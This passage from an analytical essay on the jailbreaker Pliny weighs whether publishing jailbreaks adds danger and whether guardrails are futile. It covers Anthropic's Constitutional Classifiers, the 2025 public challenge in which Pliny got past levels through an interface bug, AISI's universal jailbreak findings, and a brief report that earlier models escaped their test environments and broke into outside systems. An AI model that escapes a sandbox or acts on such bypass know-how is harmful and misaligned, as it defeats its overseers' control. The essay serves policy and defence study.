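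### How much danger publication adds

Nobody has shown that Pliny's Fable 5 post did any damage. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a review of recent use had found no sign of anyone getting past its guardrails to produce genuinely dangerous material. That supports Pliny's view of this post. But Anthropic's explanation is that Pliny had unlocked nothing important, so the episode is little evidence of what happens when someone publishes a jailbreak that unlocks something important.

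On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a technique that is already public gets the full score for how easily an attacker could obtain it, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder keeps confidential, gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore make the same flaw more severe. But a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools, as in the present-day Log4Shell example, gets the lowest rating whether or not it is public. This distinction is sensible, though the company's critics might object that it wrote the scale and would be grading its own products.

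Publishing a jailbreak, then, adds little danger when the answers it unlocks give an attacker little help. But those answers become more useful to attackers as models become more capable, and Pliny's record of apparently harmless posts comes mostly from weaker models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their attacks. They don't connect either group with Pliny's prompts, but the reports show that dangerous people want jailbreaks. Anyone can read L1B3RT4S without saying what they want it for.

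### The jailbreak Pliny held back

On 24 July 2026 Pliny announced a universal jailbreak but, unusually, did not publish it. Pliny said it would stay private for a disclosure period, for fear that releasing it would lead to "more model bans". Pliny still believed that releasing it would not make the world more dangerous.

Taken at face value, Pliny's decision is a response to politics. The same post rejected the critics' main worry, that strangers will use a published jailbreak to hurt people. The decision also fits the argument from freedom, since a ban would deny users the whole model rather than just the answers that guardrails block.

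However, if publishing a jailbreak immediately can make everyone lose access to a model, waiting is sometimes better, even for someone who considers the jailbreak harmless. Pliny also had to decide on the public's behalf that the likely consequences justified withholding something from them. AI companies make that kind of judgement whenever they build a guardrail, and Pliny has usually denied that they should.

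Secrecy may not prevent another ban. The government acted in June on a report that officials received privately, and a clearinghouse that told governments immediately could prompt the same reaction. A shared severity scale would probably help more, by helping officials distinguish a minor flaw from an emergency. Anthropic is drafting its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners partly for that reason.

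As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether Pliny has released the jailbreak, whether a developer has fixed the flaw, or how any developer replied.

Pliny could already report some flaws to Anthropic by then. Anthropic had announced a programme on 30 June, after the export-control order and more than three weeks before Pliny's post, to receive cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe its terms as unusually open. Anyone can submit a finding without a non-disclosure agreement, warn other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing and does not cover chemical or biological weapons, where Anthropic still requires secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the risks are no smaller in biology, and attribute the difference to outside pressure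 on Anthropic after the ban.

Also in July, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. It is at an early stage, and it depends on developers choosing to respond.

Access to models before release has not opened up in the same way. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, reported in September that Anthropic had paused outside cybersecurity testing of unreleased models for several weeks, after earlier models escaped their test environments in July and broke into systems at three organisations. In the same week, OpenAI and Google restricted their most advanced hacking capabilities to defenders they had vetted, but did not publish the criteria. In the newsletter's view, restricting access this way shuts out independent researchers. Someone in Pliny's position can now report a flaw in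 Fable 5 more easily, but will usually have to wait until a model is public to look for one.

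## The claim that guardrails are futile, and the 2025 dispute with Anthropic

Pliny's third argument is that guardrails don't work. Somebody breaks every guardrail, often within hours, and open-weight models soon offer similar abilities without a jailbreak. Pliny concludes that guardrails burden honest users and stop nobody who is determined. If so, it hardly matters whether people report jailbreaks privately or post them on X.

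In the December 2025 interview with Latent Space, Pliny said that people defending a model are "fighting against infinity", because attackers always have something new to try. Pliny called it "a waste of time" to connect guardrails with safety, since a seasoned attacker will "very quickly just switch models". Pliny acknowledged that guardrails may be good engineering practice and help a company with publicity and business customers. One of the hosts suggested the term "security theater" and compared guardrails to airport pat-downs.

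Pliny also thinks guardrails make models less capable and less creative. Pliny said that companies that care less about guardrails seem to get better benchmark scores for the size of their models, but gave no figures. The claim that guardrails make models worse is more plausible for refusal training, which changes the model itself, than for a classifier, which blocks some answers without changing the model.

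### Securing the system instead

Pliny wants safety work done in "meatspace", hackers' slang for the physical world, and security work focused on the software around the model. Pliny gave the example of an AI agent that knows your grandmother's credit card number and leaks it through a hole in that software. In contract work, Pliny recommends closing such holes before considering retraining the model. John V added that every tool a company attaches to a model, such as email or a browser, gives attackers another way in.

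This is sensible advice, but it mostly protects users from outsiders. Guardrails on chemical and biological weapons protect other people from a user who is planning harm, and well-secured software doesn't help against such a user. In those cases, Pliny has to rely on physical controls, such as the limits on buying pseudoephedrine.

Companies can also combine safety training with safeguards outside the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company trains its models to refuse, uses separate monitors to check conversations, suspends accounts that show a worrying pattern, and gives vetted researchers fuller access. Most of these measures operate outside the model, where Pliny wants safety work done.

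### Constitutional Classifiers

In February 2025 Anthropic announced a defence against universal jailbreaks, Pliny's speciality. The method, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), starts with a "constitution", a list of rules about what the model may and may not discuss. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude then writes many examples of permitted and forbidden requests and answers, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic uses them to train two classifiers. One checks what the user types, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears. If attackers find a new approach, the company can revise the constitution and retrain the classifiers.

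Anthropic first tested a prototype in a private bug bounty. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so its success didn't show that a usable version would resist jailbreaks as well.

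The company then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They required 23.7 per cent more computing power and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. This was a large improvement, but 440 prompts still succeeded, and a fixed list of prompts doesn't test how a person might adapt to a refusal.

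### The public challenge

Anthropic opened a public demonstration on 3 February 2025, the day of the announcement, and invited anyone to attack it for a week. It had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and an automated judge decided whether an answer was detailed enough to pass. The company wanted to know whether anyone could find a single jailbreak that worked on all eight.

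People on X urged Pliny to try. By Pliny's account, a modified version of an old jailbreak got through about four levels before the interface stopped showing new questions. Pliny resubmitted the same output, the judge accepted it, and Pliny kept clicking until the final message appeared. Pliny then explained this on X and posted a video. Anthropic replied that it had fixed a bug in the interface, that its servers showed no winner yet, and that people were welcome to keep trying.

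Pliny, now back at the first level, asked what incentive there was to start again. Pliny also asked whether Anthropic would release the data it was "farming from the community for free", and refused to continue unless it did.

On 5 February Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Latent Space says Pliny sat out this "$30k bounty".

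The system held for five days. According to The Decoder (2025), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, posted on 9 February that someone had passed all eight levels but nobody had found a universal jailbreak. By the end, four participants had passed every level. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The universal one came from the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova. Anthropic also decided to reward the two participants who had missed the advertised prizes, which brought the total to $55,000.

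Anthropic counted 339 jailbreakers, more than 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours of work. Those figures cover only people who passed at least one level. Altogether, 13,960 users spent more than 10,000 hours on the demonstration.

| Point in dispute | Pliny | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Interface bug | It let Pliny reach the end without jailbreaking the last levels | It fixed the bug and found no winner, according to Pliny |
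| Automated judge | "Very buggy", with wrong passes and wrong failures | A rerun would have changed 0.26 per cent of results |
| One jailbreak for every level | Unclear what counts as one when the questions change | This was the purpose of the challenge |
| The data | Participants deserve to see it, if necessary after a delay | No known public reply |

Anthropic's published results leave out the interface bug, even though it started the dispute. They do report faults in the judge, which refused to grade about one per cent of submissions, and ten per cent on the fourth question. But the 0.26 per cent figure measures only how often a rerun would have given a different result. How often a chemist would have disagreed with the judge would be a better test of Pliny's complaint.

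The charge of moving the goalposts is weaker. The phrase came from one of the podcast's hosts, and Anthropic's private bounty had already required a single jailbreak for all ten questions. Pliny himself objected that "one jailbreak" is hard to define when the inputs change and the attack takes several messages. Anthropic's borderline case suggests that this objection was reasonable, since the participant had to alter the jailbreak for some questions and supply parts of the answer to the last one.

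The host recalled that Pliny and Leike had argued at the time, but neither Leike nor Anthropic seems to have publicly answered the demand for open data.

### Who should get the attack data

In its results, Anthropic thanked the participants for "invaluable data". The $55,000 averages about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours, but all of it went to the four winning entries. More than 330 other people who had passed at least one level got nothing. They had volunteered, and most of them probably enjoyed it, but a company valued in the billions was collecting research material from unpaid people, and it's reasonable for them to ask for a copy of it.

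Other developers could have used the data to train their own classifiers, and outsiders could have checked the judge's decisions. John V told Latent Space that several AI security start-ups already use material from the BASI server to build their products. Pliny has also obtained open data from HackAPrompt, a competition in attacking AI models, which ran a Pliny track on the condition that its data would be public.

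The case for secrecy is that a complete release would have included detailed answers about chemical weapons, as well as working jailbreaks for a system that Anthropic meant to use in its products. Even after Anthropic repaired its own system, the same jailbreaks might have worked on models from companies with weaker defences.

Pliny left room for compromise by accepting a delay and saying it was fine to withhold a dataset from a "direct enemy". Anthropic could have removed the dangerous answers and successful jailbreaks and, once it had repaired the system, shared the rest with other developers and academic researchers. That would have given defenders most of the benefit. A public release is harder to justify, because a large collection of near misses could also help someone build a better attack.

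Pliny's demand for open data is in tension with the claim that guardrails are futile, because helping start-ups build guardrails is a reason to release attack data only if guardrails are worth building. But Pliny's main reason was to advance the craft of prompting and give ordinary people better tools for exploring models, which would be useful to users even if every guardrail failed.

### What replaced the 2025 system

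Anthropic described a successor in *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* in January 2026. A probe that uses little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. The system increases compute use by about one per cent. In a month of real traffic, it refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests.

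The probe is a better guardrail that came out of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model. According to the podcast's page, Pliny and John V think this research is a better path than training models to refuse.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how each stage of the design performed against human attackers. The paper counts a vulnerability as serious if it gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

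| Design | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier reading both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty, but outside experts found some |
| Final version with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | None |

These results are encouraging, but the number of vulnerabilities is small. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious vulnerabilities, so luck may explain part of the drop to one. The experts who broke the two-stage version worked outside the bounty and needed considerable effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended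 systems.

### The price of a jailbreak

Pliny's first premise is broadly right, and the companies hardly dispute it. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences, and OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. Both companies aim to make jailbreaks difficult to find.

According to the blog profile *The man who breaks every AI in hours*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, posted on 21 January 2025 that no AI company on Earth could stop Pliny for 24 hours. Two weeks later, hundreds of people failed for five days to beat Anthropic's challenge. That doesn't quite refute Yudkowsky, because Pliny gave up after the bug and the classifiers covered only one subject. Yudkowsky meant the remark as a criticism of the companies, and someone who agreed with it could conclude that they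 shouldn't release powerful models until their guardrails hold, which is the opposite of what Pliny wants.

Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI found a way past the protections of every system it tested, but that the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak had grown from minutes to several hours over successive models. Finding one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

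The best evidence for Pliny's claim comes from GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. OpenAI reported that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing, often within hours, and that they seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to block each one before the launch, but the institute expected to find more like them. But unlike criminals, its testers could read the exact policy and the safety monitor's reasoning, and they saw immediately whether the classifiers had flagged an attempt.

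A guardrail that takes specialists with inside information a few hours to break won't deter a government's hackers, but it may well deter a beginner. In biology, OpenAI worries most about beginners, because experts need less help. So Pliny's "seasoned attacker" is a poor test of whether guardrails do any good.

OpenAI also argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, so an attacker who needs a fresh jailbreak for each one faces exponentially rising effort. Suppose an attack has 50 steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of getting past the guardrails. The chance of completing all 50 without a block is about half of one per cent. But if the attacker can retry a blocked step without penalty, completing all 50 takes about 56 tries on average. The guardrail works only if blocks have consequences, such as a suspended account. A universal jailbreak defeats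 this strategy because it works at every step, which makes AISI's findings more worrying than a long list of narrow jailbreaks would be.

Some jailbreaks also make the model worse at its job. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32 per cent with the other. But companies can't count on this. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6 per cent on a cybersecurity benchmark without a jailbreak and 83.0 per cent with the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search. OpenAI's safeguards cut that jailbreak's success rate to 10 per cent at first, and to zero after further repairs.

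All these hours are the time it takes to find a jailbreak, not to copy a published one, so guardrails would look less futile if people like Pliny didn't publish what they find.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Pliny's second premise is that attackers can switch to an open-weight model. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where guardrails matter more. The research group Epoch AI estimated the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months in October, and AISI estimated it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

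Someone who switches models therefore gets an older level of ability. AISI has found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own doubles every few months, so a model six months behind can be a much weaker assistant.

The value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose a closed model released in January can find flaws in widely used software, and an open-weight model matches it in July. If the guardrails hold, software companies with vetted access have six months to find and repair those flaws first. That is enough time to update a web browser, but not nearly enough to replace old equipment in every hospital. OpenAI makes a similar argument for giving defenders access now, while its models are better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and calls this "an opportunity that may narrow as offensive capabilities improve".

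Six months is less useful in biology, where preparing vaccines and protective equipment for an unknown threat can take years. But developers of open-weight models may be able to withhold some dangerous abilities for longer. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing hazardous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, although further training might restore what the developers had left out.

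The delay disappears if someone posts a universal jailbreak the day the closed model is released, because attackers then get the newest abilities immediately. If nobody does, the guardrail is most useful in the first few months and loses much of its value as open-weight models catch up. Pliny's premise is a good reason for companies to loosen restrictions on older models, but a poor reason to release new models without restrictions.
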